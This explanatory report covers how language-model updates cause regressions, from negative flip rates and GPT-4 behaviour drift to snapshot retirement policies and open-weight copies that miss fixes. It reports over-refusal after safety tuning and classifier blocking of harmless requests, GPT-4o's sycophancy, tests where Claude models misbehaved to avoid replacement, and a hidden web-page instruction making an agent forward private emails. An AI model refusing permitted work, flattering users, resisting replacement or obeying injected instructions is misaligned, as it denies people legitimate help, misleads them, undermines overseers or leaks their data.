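A regression is something the old version did acceptably and the new one does not. On a test with right and wrong answers, each item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measure the damage with the negative flip rate,

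NFR = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ old(x_i) = y_i and new(x_i) ≠ y_i ]

where N is the number of items, y_i is the correct answer to question x_i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new version correctly answers 80 of the 200 questions the old one missed, but gets 50 of the 800 wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, and the negative flip rate, the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, is 50/1,000 = 5%. The change in accuracy always equals the share gained minus the share lost, or 8% − 5% = 3 percentage points. The same rise could come from 30 gains and no losses, or from 180 gains and 150 losses.

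Other researchers divide by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 50/800 = 6.25% in this example. The two rates can differ much more when the old version was weak. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model that Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned for school mathematics, solved 3.4% of the test problems. Its successor, Phi 1.5, had a negative flip rate of 2.0%, which means it failed 59% of the problems that Phi 1 had solved.

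*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) applies this second measure to five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the results are below. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice test, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MBPP consists of tasks that require writing short Python programs.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old version right | Of these, new version wrong |
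|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP | +2.8 points | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |

Gemma 2 is a far better model than Gemma 1.1, but it answered incorrectly a quarter of the MMLU-Pro questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. Part of this is luck, because some of the old versions' correct answers must have been guesses. The models had to answer MMLU-Pro without reasoning first, and the old versions were right on less than half of the questions. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 already solved about nine problems in ten, the update caused very few regressions.

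### Separating real changes from luck

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, asking each model every question ten times to reduce the role of luck. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher. Cacioli classed it as reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. On most of the rest, both versions were always right or always wrong.

Cacioli's threshold is lenient, since a difference of two answers out of ten was enough. If both versions really got a question right half the time, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about half of all trials. But the median change among the 560 questions was nine answers out of ten, which chance can't explain. Most of Qwen's gains and losses were therefore real, and they largely cancelled out, leaving the published improvement of 2.8 points.

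The losses also varied by subject. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a law firm might have been better off with the older model. Llama 3.1 improved in law and got worse in physics.

Most tests run each question once. For the Llama update, Cacioli found that comparing single answers marked 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten attempts. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the repeated test had classed as changed, although some of those 179 are probably noise that passed the lenient threshold. A list of negative flips from a single run is a reasonable starting point, but each flip needs a few more runs before anyone treats it as a fault.

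### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Whether a change counts as a regression also depends on what the user considers acceptable. The best-known example comes from 2023, when many people suspected GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

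"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding. The prompt asked for "the code only", and each reply went unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. GPT-3.5's share fell from 22% to 2%.

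Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this change in behaviour did not show a loss of capability, because fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability that the model acquired in pretraining. The judge had rejected the June version's replies because they contained extra text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

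The later version of the paper includes this check, and the result supports the objection. After the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. The extra text was mostly three backquotes before the code and three after it, which chat programs use to display code neatly.

Either way, a program that passes each reply straight to Python breaks, because Python stops at the backquotes however good the code between them is. The number of replies such a program could use fell from 26 to 5, so for that program the update caused at least 21 negative flips, even though the number of correct solutions rose from 26 to 35 when the markers were ignored. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction does affect the repair. The customer could remove the markers with a line or two of code and would then get correct solutions more often than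 before the update, but could not restore a lost capability that way.

The dispute over mathematics was similar. In the first version of the paper, the researchers tested whether the models could recognise prime numbers, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers with no factors below 30. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change had looked like a collapse in ability.

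Chen and colleagues then added 500 random composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This probably doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because most random composites have a small factor, which the March version could find by working through the steps. The June version didn't follow the instruction to think step by step and gave replies that averaged four characters, so customers who relied on step-by-step reasoning got worse answers.

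An update can also repair a program by accident. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside a question-answering program that could read replies only in a set format. The March version often did not follow the format, and the program answered 1.2% of the questions correctly. With the June version, it answered 37.8% correctly. Zou later told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse.

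### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Customers rely on many model behaviors that their prompts don't request. Someone who builds a travel adviser may want it to mention visas but leave this out of the prompt because the model already does it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such behaviors persist after an update.

The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers varied which 10 they included. They checked the answers of three dated snapshots of GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

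When the researchers moved a prompt from one version to a later one, compliance with a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large losses were more common for unstated requirements. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of them, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 snapshots, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text and 14% less likely to mention customer support in product descriptions. Both were snapshots of "GPT-4o", so a customer who used that alias could have seen these declines without changing anything.

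Yang, Shi and colleagues found that as they put more requirements into a prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, with performance falling by up to 19%. It therefore seems more sensible to state the requirements that matter most and test the others after each update than to state every requirement.

Newer models also show losses that don't appear in an overall score. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) rates models on several qualities in conversations, including some with people who want emotional support. One quality is "advice restraint", which broadly means not rushing to offer solutions. In a test of 30 conversations, GPT-5's score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), but the drop was not visible in its total score. GPT-5.4 recovered 1.71 points but was still 0.65 below GPT-4.1.

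The update from Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.6-27B lowered advice restraint by only 0.33 points over 159 conversations, and the latest Anthropic models in the study had no drop like GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, did the scoring, so comparisons between companies call for some caution. The drop within OpenAI's series is harder to dismiss because the same judge rated both versions.

### Safety fixes that block harmless requests

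A patch for one fault can cause another. Safety training, for example, is known to make models refuse some harmless requests. A developer usually trains a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals to the wording of these requests. The model learns to refuse in response to the words that signal harm, but also in response to harmless words that appear alongside them. If many of the harmful requests start with "Write a detailed guide to", the model may become more likely to refuse to write a guide to pruning roses.

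*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that after safety fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate for requests that only sounded toxic rose above 20%. A typical example would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Few everyday requests sound like this, so such a model would wrongly refuse a much smaller share of all requests. Still, the probability of a refusal rose early in training even for an ordinary request.

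GPT-4 also became more cautious between March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues found that it directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the questions came with a popular jailbreak, the share fell from 78% to 31%. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably strengthened its safety measures. Over the same months, the share of opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. This was a severe regression for a researcher using GPT-4 to study the opinions in its training data, though many people would call it an improvement, since a chatbot has no obvious reason to take sides in politics.

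Some safety patches also reduce general ability, as Han and Takahashi's rank-one patch did in Qwen3.5-27B.

Classifiers can have the same side effect without any change to the model. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifiers sent so many harmless requests to Claude Opus 4.8 that independent testers could not easily measure how good Fable 5 was. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, saw a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

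Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. By September, Anthropic expected some users to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, in addition to the earlier reduction for biology. Loosening a classifier is also an update, and it can cause the opposite regression by letting through harmful requests that the classifier used to catch.

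### Changes that pass separately and fail together

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked good in testing. One reason changes can work separately but fail together is that a task may tolerate either one but not both. Suppose a model needs at least 500 words of reasoning to solve a certain kind of problem and normally writes 800. A new system prompt and a new default setting each shorten its reasoning by 200 words. With either change alone, the model still writes 600 words and solves the problem. With both, it writes 400 and fails.

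The same can happen with instructions in a prompt. For example, according to LeadDev, the line about brevity in Claude Code's prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, the steps at which it uses another program.

Chen and colleagues measured a related effect by asking GPT-4 to edit sentences from scientific papers by adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks or capitalising every letter. Between March and June 2023, its success with each instruction alone changed by no more than four points. But its success at removing quotation marks and adding commas together fell by 24 points over the same period. A customer who tested the instructions only separately would have missed this drop.

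Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Testing ten changes individually takes ten tests, but they form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. A developer can at least test the combination it plans to release, as OpenAI did, but this catches a fault only if the tests cover it.

Small losses can also add up. If a test can't reliably detect a drop of less than one point, five changes that each lower the score by 0.8 points may all pass, and the finished model will be four points worse. Developers can easily miss this if they compare each candidate only with the version just before it, so it helps to keep an old version as a fixed point of comparison. A small change to the training can also have a large effect. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that performance can shift abruptly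 even when a developer only adds more data from similar sources.

Repeated edits to the same weights are an extreme case. Each ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. After n edits, that weight matrix is

W_n = W + a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + … + a_nb_nᵀ

where each pair of vectors a and b encodes one edit. An unrelated input k now produces W k plus an error of a₁(b₁ᵀk) + … + a_n(b_nᵀk). Each term may be tiny. But if the terms point in random directions, their sum grows roughly with the square root of n, so 1,000 edits cause about 32 times the error of one. If they point the same way, they cause 1,000 times the error. The later edits disturb the earlier ones in the same manner, which would help to explain why ROME and MEMIT failed almost completely after 1,000 corrections.

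Different kinds of patch also interfere with one another. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combined fact edits, unlearning and compression on the same models. Compression made the other changes work less well, unlearning was especially hard on a compressed model, and the outcome depended substantially on the order. A developer who has tested an edit followed by compression therefore can't assume that the reverse order is safe. If the budget allows, it is probably better to train all the corrections into a clean earlier version at once than to keep adding patches.

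### Training an update to break less

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues studied what happens when a company adapts a general model to one task with a low-rank adapter and has to train a new adapter after the general model changes. They used the same data and procedure to train the adapter for each version. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 still changed the answers to 10.3% of the items from right to wrong on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, while accuracy hardly changed.

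Their method, MUSCLE, trains the new adapter further, using both the old and the new model as teachers. At each token of a training text, the procedure checks whether the adapted model would predict the correct token. If it would, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the new model. If not, training pulls them towards those of the old model, which may have got this token right. The loss is

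L = (1/n) Σ_i [ m_i KL(p_old ‖ p) + (1 − m_i) KL(p_new ‖ p) ]

where n is the number of tokens, p stands for the probabilities of the model in training, and m_i is 1 if its prediction at token i is wrong and 0 if it is right.

| Update | Test | Negative flip rate, ordinary and MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary and MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 10.3% and 6.1% | 72.9% and 79.5% |
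| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | PIQA (everyday physics) | 11.6% and 7.6% | 74.8% and 79.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K | 5.9% and 4.2% | 48.2% and 50.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 3.1% and 3.3% | 78.0% and 77.9% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 2.0% and 2.0% | 30.0% and 27.0% |

MUSCLE's best result is a 41% reduction in negative flips, for Llama on HellaSwag. Some of this comes from a better model, because MUSCLE also cut total errors by about 24%, and a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to get wrong what the old version got right. The rest suggests that learning from the old version does help. The method works best when the two versions are about equally accurate. When the old version is very weak, as Phi 1 was at mathematics, learning from it adds little and may limit the new version's accuracy.

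A host with millions of customers would find this harder, since MUSCLE needs training data for each task. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists other approaches, including a fixed limit on the flip rate during training and choosing between the old and new models' answers for each request. Sheng and Lu tried a version of the second approach, sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, and the 1.8-point gain came from a test of only 164 programming problems. The old model repaired some negative flips, but it also gave wrong answers to some questions that the new model would have answered correctly.

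### What a customer can test

No developer can test every customer's use, so customers have to do some of the testing themselves. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down how the model must behave, group test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and adopt a new version only if it meets the threshold set for each group.

Their example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. Code that works with a database has to pass more than 95% of its tests, including certain mandatory ones. Every answer in JSON, a format that other programs read, has to follow the format exactly. Security tests must find no violations. The customer records the model's name and the time of each run. If the new version fails in any of these groups of tests, the customer can change the prompt, revise the program around the model or fall back on another model, and tests again.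 Keeping the groups separate prevents better database code from making up for a security hole.

In a small trial, they wrote 25 prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output, and tried them on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They produced the answers by hand and assessed many of them by inspection. Database and authentication code was mostly stable, but structured output varied a good deal. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested data. Such faults would stop a program that depends on the output. However, the seven models differ in size as well as age, so a difference between Haiku and Opus is not necessarily a regression caused by an update.

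The three to five runs of each prompt are also too few for such strict thresholds. A model that breaks the format in 20% of its answers still has a 33% chance of getting five in a row right. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a customer needs about 300 answers without a failure. Strict thresholds can also produce false alarms. With 100 tests and a requirement of more than 95% correct, a model whose true rate is 96% would fail about 37% of the time, even if it had not changed. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough of what matters.

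Running the old and new versions side by side on the same prompts would reduce false alarms, because the customer could look at the negative flips instead of relying on a fixed pass rate. *RADE* (2026) recommends two sets of tests for each update: a permanent one, which shows whether old abilities have survived, and a fresh one, which reflects how requests have changed. It also suggests measuring how often the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. Such a change may be an improvement, so someone has to inspect the cases. The measure also misses correct answers that become wrong ones, so customers still need to score the answers.

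The permanent test set should include requirements that the prompt doesn't state, because compliance with those is most likely to fall sharply. A customer can find some of them by reading a few dozen good answers from the old version and noting what they have in common. But the tests can block a faulty update only if the provider lets customers stay on the old snapshot while they test. With a silent update, the new version is already in use when testing begins.

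## Keeping an old version or taking the corrected one

A customer who wants time to test an update can pin a snapshot, which means staying on it instead of following an alias. Pinning protects the customer from regressions and lets a scientist repeat an experiment on the same weights. It also keeps every fault in those weights, including any that nobody had discovered when the customer pinned the snapshot.

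### A medical product with a known fault

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that checks prescriptions for wrong doses. The company tested the program with one snapshot of a hosted model and pinned the program to that snapshot. A pharmacist discovers that the model often overlooks the lower doses that patients with kidney disease need. The model's developer has a corrected snapshot ready and could move every customer to it at once.

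The main argument for requiring customers to take the corrected version is that patients are in danger now, and they never chose the old one. Customers also tend to put off updates when they can. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) cites 2014 data showing that less than 29% of Windows systems were up to date.

The argument for letting the company choose is that the corrected snapshot may get other prescriptions wrong. Say the program checks 10,000 prescriptions a month, 500 of them for patients with kidney disease. On those 500, the old snapshot makes 50 errors and the new one makes 10. On the other 9,500, the new snapshot corrects 95 of the old one's errors but makes 95 new ones. The update therefore prevents 40 errors a month. But the company knows that the old snapshot's 50 errors are among the kidney prescriptions, so it can have a pharmacist check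 all 500 by hand. The new snapshot's 95 new errors are harder to catch because they could be anywhere in the other 9,500. If the pharmacist catches more than 40 of the 50 kidney errors, patients are safer with the old snapshot and the pharmacist's check than with the new snapshot alone.

So it seems right to let the company stay on the old snapshot for the few weeks its tests take, provided it starts the manual checks immediately. This works only if the program can recognise the patients at risk. If the model overlooked doses at random, the company would have to update at once or switch the program off. The company also has to hear about the fault, and only two of nine providers mark safety-relevant changes in their changelogs.

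A customer who pins a version can't refuse every patch, because the host can still add a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A classifier works well against a jailbreak but would be much harder to use against missed kidney doses, since it would need to identify the right dose.

### When one user's refusal harms others

In ordinary software, a user who doesn't install a security patch can endanger other users. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers that lacked the patch, in over 150 countries.

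August and colleagues model this with users who value a program at v, somewhere between 0 and 1. A user who leaves it unpatched expects to lose

(π_s α_s u + π_i α_i) v

where u is the size of the unpatched population. The first term covers attacks that spread among unpatched computers, with π_s the probability that such an attack appears and α_s the size of the damage. The second covers attacks that don't depend on how many others are unpatched.

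If π_s α_s is 0.4, π_i α_i is 0.05 and u is 0.3, a user with v = 0.5 has an expected loss of (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.085. If testing and installing patches costs this user 0.10, and accepting automatic patches costs 0.09 because they sometimes crash the system, the user will do neither, ignoring the extra risk to everyone else.

August and colleagues propose that the vendor sell the right to decide about patches. Users who give up this "patching right" pay less and get every patch automatically. A discount of 0.01 would persuade the user in the example to give it up. But as others accept, u falls and staying unpatched becomes safer, much as skipping a vaccine is safer when most people are vaccinated. At u = 0.1, the expected loss from staying unpatched is only 0.045, so the vendor must offer the remaining users a bigger discount.

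In the model, the best prices greatly reduce the unpatched population and raise the vendor's profit. But when automatic patching is cheap, these prices can leave society worse off, partly because fewer people use the program. Automatic patches also carry risks. The cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX lost $14 million because inadequate testing failed to reveal that its transfer process was incompatible with a software update.

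The argument only partly applies to AI models. If one hospital keeps the snapshot that overlooks kidney disease, the risk at other hospitals stays the same, so the term with u disappears. The harm falls on the hospital's own patients, who have no counterpart in the mathematical model because there the person who skips the patch also bears the direct loss. The main reason to limit the hospital's choice is therefore to protect its patients rather than other customers.

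Attacks on AI agents fit the model better. Suppose someone hides instructions in a web page that make a particular snapshot forward private emails when it reads the page. The more customers use that snapshot, the more the attacker gains from writing the page. August and colleagues count this incentive as part of the risk that grows with u.

A person who wants help with a cyberattack can choose whichever available snapshot is easiest to jailbreak. Moving 99% of customers off that snapshot does little to prevent this if anyone can still sign up to use it. Closing the old snapshot to new customers or screening its inputs with a new classifier would help more.

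### How much notice customers get

Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it may retire them sooner if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. It doesn't define those concerns, so a customer with a medical product can't tell in advance whether a fault like the one above would qualify.

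Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, down from at least six months in a 2025 version. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 about six months' notice in 2025, while users of Opus 4.5 learned on 23 November 2026 that the model would be retired on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Some hosts set their own notice periods. DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days, though it may adjust this for commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has two sets of rules, depending on when it launched the model, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* and the newer *Model lifecycle*.

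| Provider and type of model | Stated notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | At least 60 days |
| Bedrock, launched before 7 September 2026 | At least 6 months |
| Bedrock, launched since then | 6 months or 45 days, mostly 6 months |
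| DigitalOcean | 14 days |

OpenAI has not always given the minimum notice it promises. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4.1 and the last two dated GPT-4o snapshots on its list would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half the promised minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason on its list.

Both companies name a replacement for each retired model and advise customers to test it before switching. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, so a customer who pinned GPT-4o to avoid small changes now faces about two years of changes at once. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model, so a customer who corrected a fault by fine-tuning GPT-4o loses the correction. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will not be able to start new training through OpenAI's self-service platform.

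Requests to Anthropic's models fail after the models' retirement date. Some hosts redirect requests for old models instead. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq automatically moves requests for certain older Llama models to newer ones. A redirect is convenient for a chatbot, but a failed request is probably safer for the program that checks prescriptions. The hospital would notice the outage, whereas the redirected program would keep checking doses with a model nobody had tested for the job.

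### Models that outlive their retirement

A model can stay on sale elsewhere after its developer stops offering it directly. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS kept it on Bedrock until 10 September in its main regions. Abraham and Bucknall count a gap of 143 days, but AWS scheduled later end dates in other regions. These were 13 November in regions including Mumbai and São Paulo, and 27 November in Canada, 221 days after Anthropic's date.

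Cohere's command-r-03-2024 had a longer gap. Cohere's *Deprecations* lists 15 September 2025 as the date the model left its API, and Bedrock served it until 19 August 2026, 338 days later. For Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in July 2025, the gap in Canada was about 16 months.

The gap gives customers more time to move, but the developer may charge more for an older model once it has been in its final period on Bedrock for at least three months. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* lists $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at this stage. The charge resembles a price on patching rights because staying on the old version costs more, although AWS doesn't present it as a security measure. AWS also closes these models to new customers, which limits what a newcomer looking for a weak old model can do. Existing customers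 may lose access after 15 days without using them.

It is less clear who would repair a fault found during the gap. By Anthropic's definition, a model no longer receives updates once it is "legacy", a stage that comes before retirement. If a hospital had reported a dosing error in Claude 3 Haiku in July 2026, Anthropic would have had no users of the model on its own API to protect, and AWS would have been serving a model it had not trained. Bedrock's newer rules prevent such a gap for GPT-6.1 Sol by tying it to OpenAI's retirement terms, including the safety exception.

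### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Users protested, and Altman soon announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. Willison quotes Altman promising "plenty of notice" before any future removal. *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*, a news digest from that month, reports that Altman called the abrupt removal a mistake.

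OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had needed more time to move work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. That preference is awkward for OpenAI because the warmth was hard to separate from sycophancy, a known fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the style people had become attached to as complacent and people-pleasing. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic, so some users found the corrected model worse.

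OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days was not much notice, although users had known since August that the model might go. Programmers who used the chat version through the API had about three months, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. When OpenAI later retired other models from ChatGPT, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

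OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had better personalities and more settings for tone. If the 0.1% refers to all users, it understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. Still, keeping a model for a small group takes computing capacity away from everyone else.

The protest continued after the retirement. In October 2026, shortly before the oldest GPT-4o snapshot was due to leave the API, a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it no longer develops. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the proposal covers only the trained model, not the data or methods behind it. Publishing the weights would give users permanent access, but OpenAI could no longer correct the model for them.

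Organisations' ChatGPT workspaces switch to the newest models by default, but organisations can turn older ones back on for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This compromise gives most customers corrections without any action on their part and lets those with a reason to wait do so.

### Preserved weights and repeatable research

A developer can also retire a model without destroying it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. The company's reasons included the loss to users and researchers, the possibility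 that models have morally relevant experiences, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved to avoid replacement.

A company can store an old model's weights cheaply, but keeping the model available to users is expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company's promise to preserve weights as going beyond anything at other AI companies, but he also wanted some form of continued access.

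Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3 in February 2026, keeping it available to paying users of the Claude app and, by request, on the API after retiring it on 5 January. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. In December 2026, it still only hoped to make past models public again "at some point".

Some critics object to retiring models at all. Starlight (2026), writing on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired. Newer ones are less averse, which Starlight suspects may reflect an unhealthy adaptation. A model's statements about its own retirement are weak evidence either way, because they are shaped by training and, as Anthropic acknowledges, by the context of the interview.

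Scientists can no longer repeat a study once the model versions it used are withdrawn. Michaelov and colleagues point out that this has happened to part of Chen and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's changing behaviour, because both versions of GPT-3.5 it tested are gone. The time available for repeating a study can be short. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. If a study of the model had begun six months into that period and taken eight months to appear, it would have been impossible to repeat by the time it was published.

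Michaelov and colleagues say that, to reduce the problem, a host would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give credible assurance that it does both. They know of no provider that does all of this. Researchers can at least record the version and date, so that later readers know when they definitely shouldn't expect the same behaviour.

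Some studies don't need the old model. If a hosted model produces a mathematical proof, anyone can check the proof after the model is no longer available. But checking a claim about the model's error rate, or how it compares with another model, requires access to the model itself. For such work, Michaelov and colleagues recommend open weights, because researchers can store a copy and rerun it on a known setup.

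Researchers studying a fault also need the version that has it. Someone investigating why GPT-4o flattered its users learns little from a corrected model, and the old one can do little harm in a laboratory where nobody relies on its advice. Developers could give researchers access by request, as with Opus 3, without keeping the faulty version in general use.

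## Open-weight copies that never receive the fix

A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that exact model whatever its developer does later, which is a problem when the model has a fault. Many people who run an open-weight model got it from someone other than the developer, often in an altered form, and a correction helps them only if somebody applies it to their version.

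### Withdrawing, correcting and recalling

Suppose a developer finds that its open-weight model gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. The developer can withdraw the download, which stops new users from getting the model at that address, and publish a corrected version, which existing users may install if they hear about it. But it can't recall copies already downloaded, because they are stored on other people's computers and run without contacting the developer.

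*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have reversed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The comparison is a little uneven, because the GPT-4o update had a known fault, while Casper and colleagues don't name one in gpt-oss-120b. One person can also download a model many times, so the number of users may be lower, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

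Withdrawing a model can still limit its spread. Bengio and colleagues note that when a platform removes a model, casual users have trouble finding it, though a determined person can get it from someone who kept or re-uploaded it. That helps somewhat if the danger is misuse. For a fault like the bad medical advice, withdrawal alone could make things worse, because people already running the model would keep the fault and lose the page where they might have seen a warning. It seems better to leave the page up, put the warning at the top and link to the corrected version.

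### How many copies there are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked derivatives, which are made by further training, merging or compressing existing models, to the models they came from. The links form family trees, some of them very large. IBM's Granite 3.1 has a small tree of 147 models. IBM's own model has 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18 have descendants, but the tree spans five generations. If IBM corrected the model at the root, somebody would have to update or replace the other 146 for the whole tree to have the correction.

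Some uploaders leave out the tags that record these links, so the real families are probably larger. Only 67% of the models have a model card, the page that describes a model's uses and known problems. Laufer and colleagues also found that a derivative's card tends to be shorter than its parent's and to rely more on templates and automatic text. A warning in the developer's card can therefore be missing even from models derived directly from the original.

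*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. In the last of those years, three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded developer that trains its own models. Quantised models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Someone who gets a DeepSeek model from a repackager will receive a correction from DeepSeek only after the repackager has converted the corrected weights.

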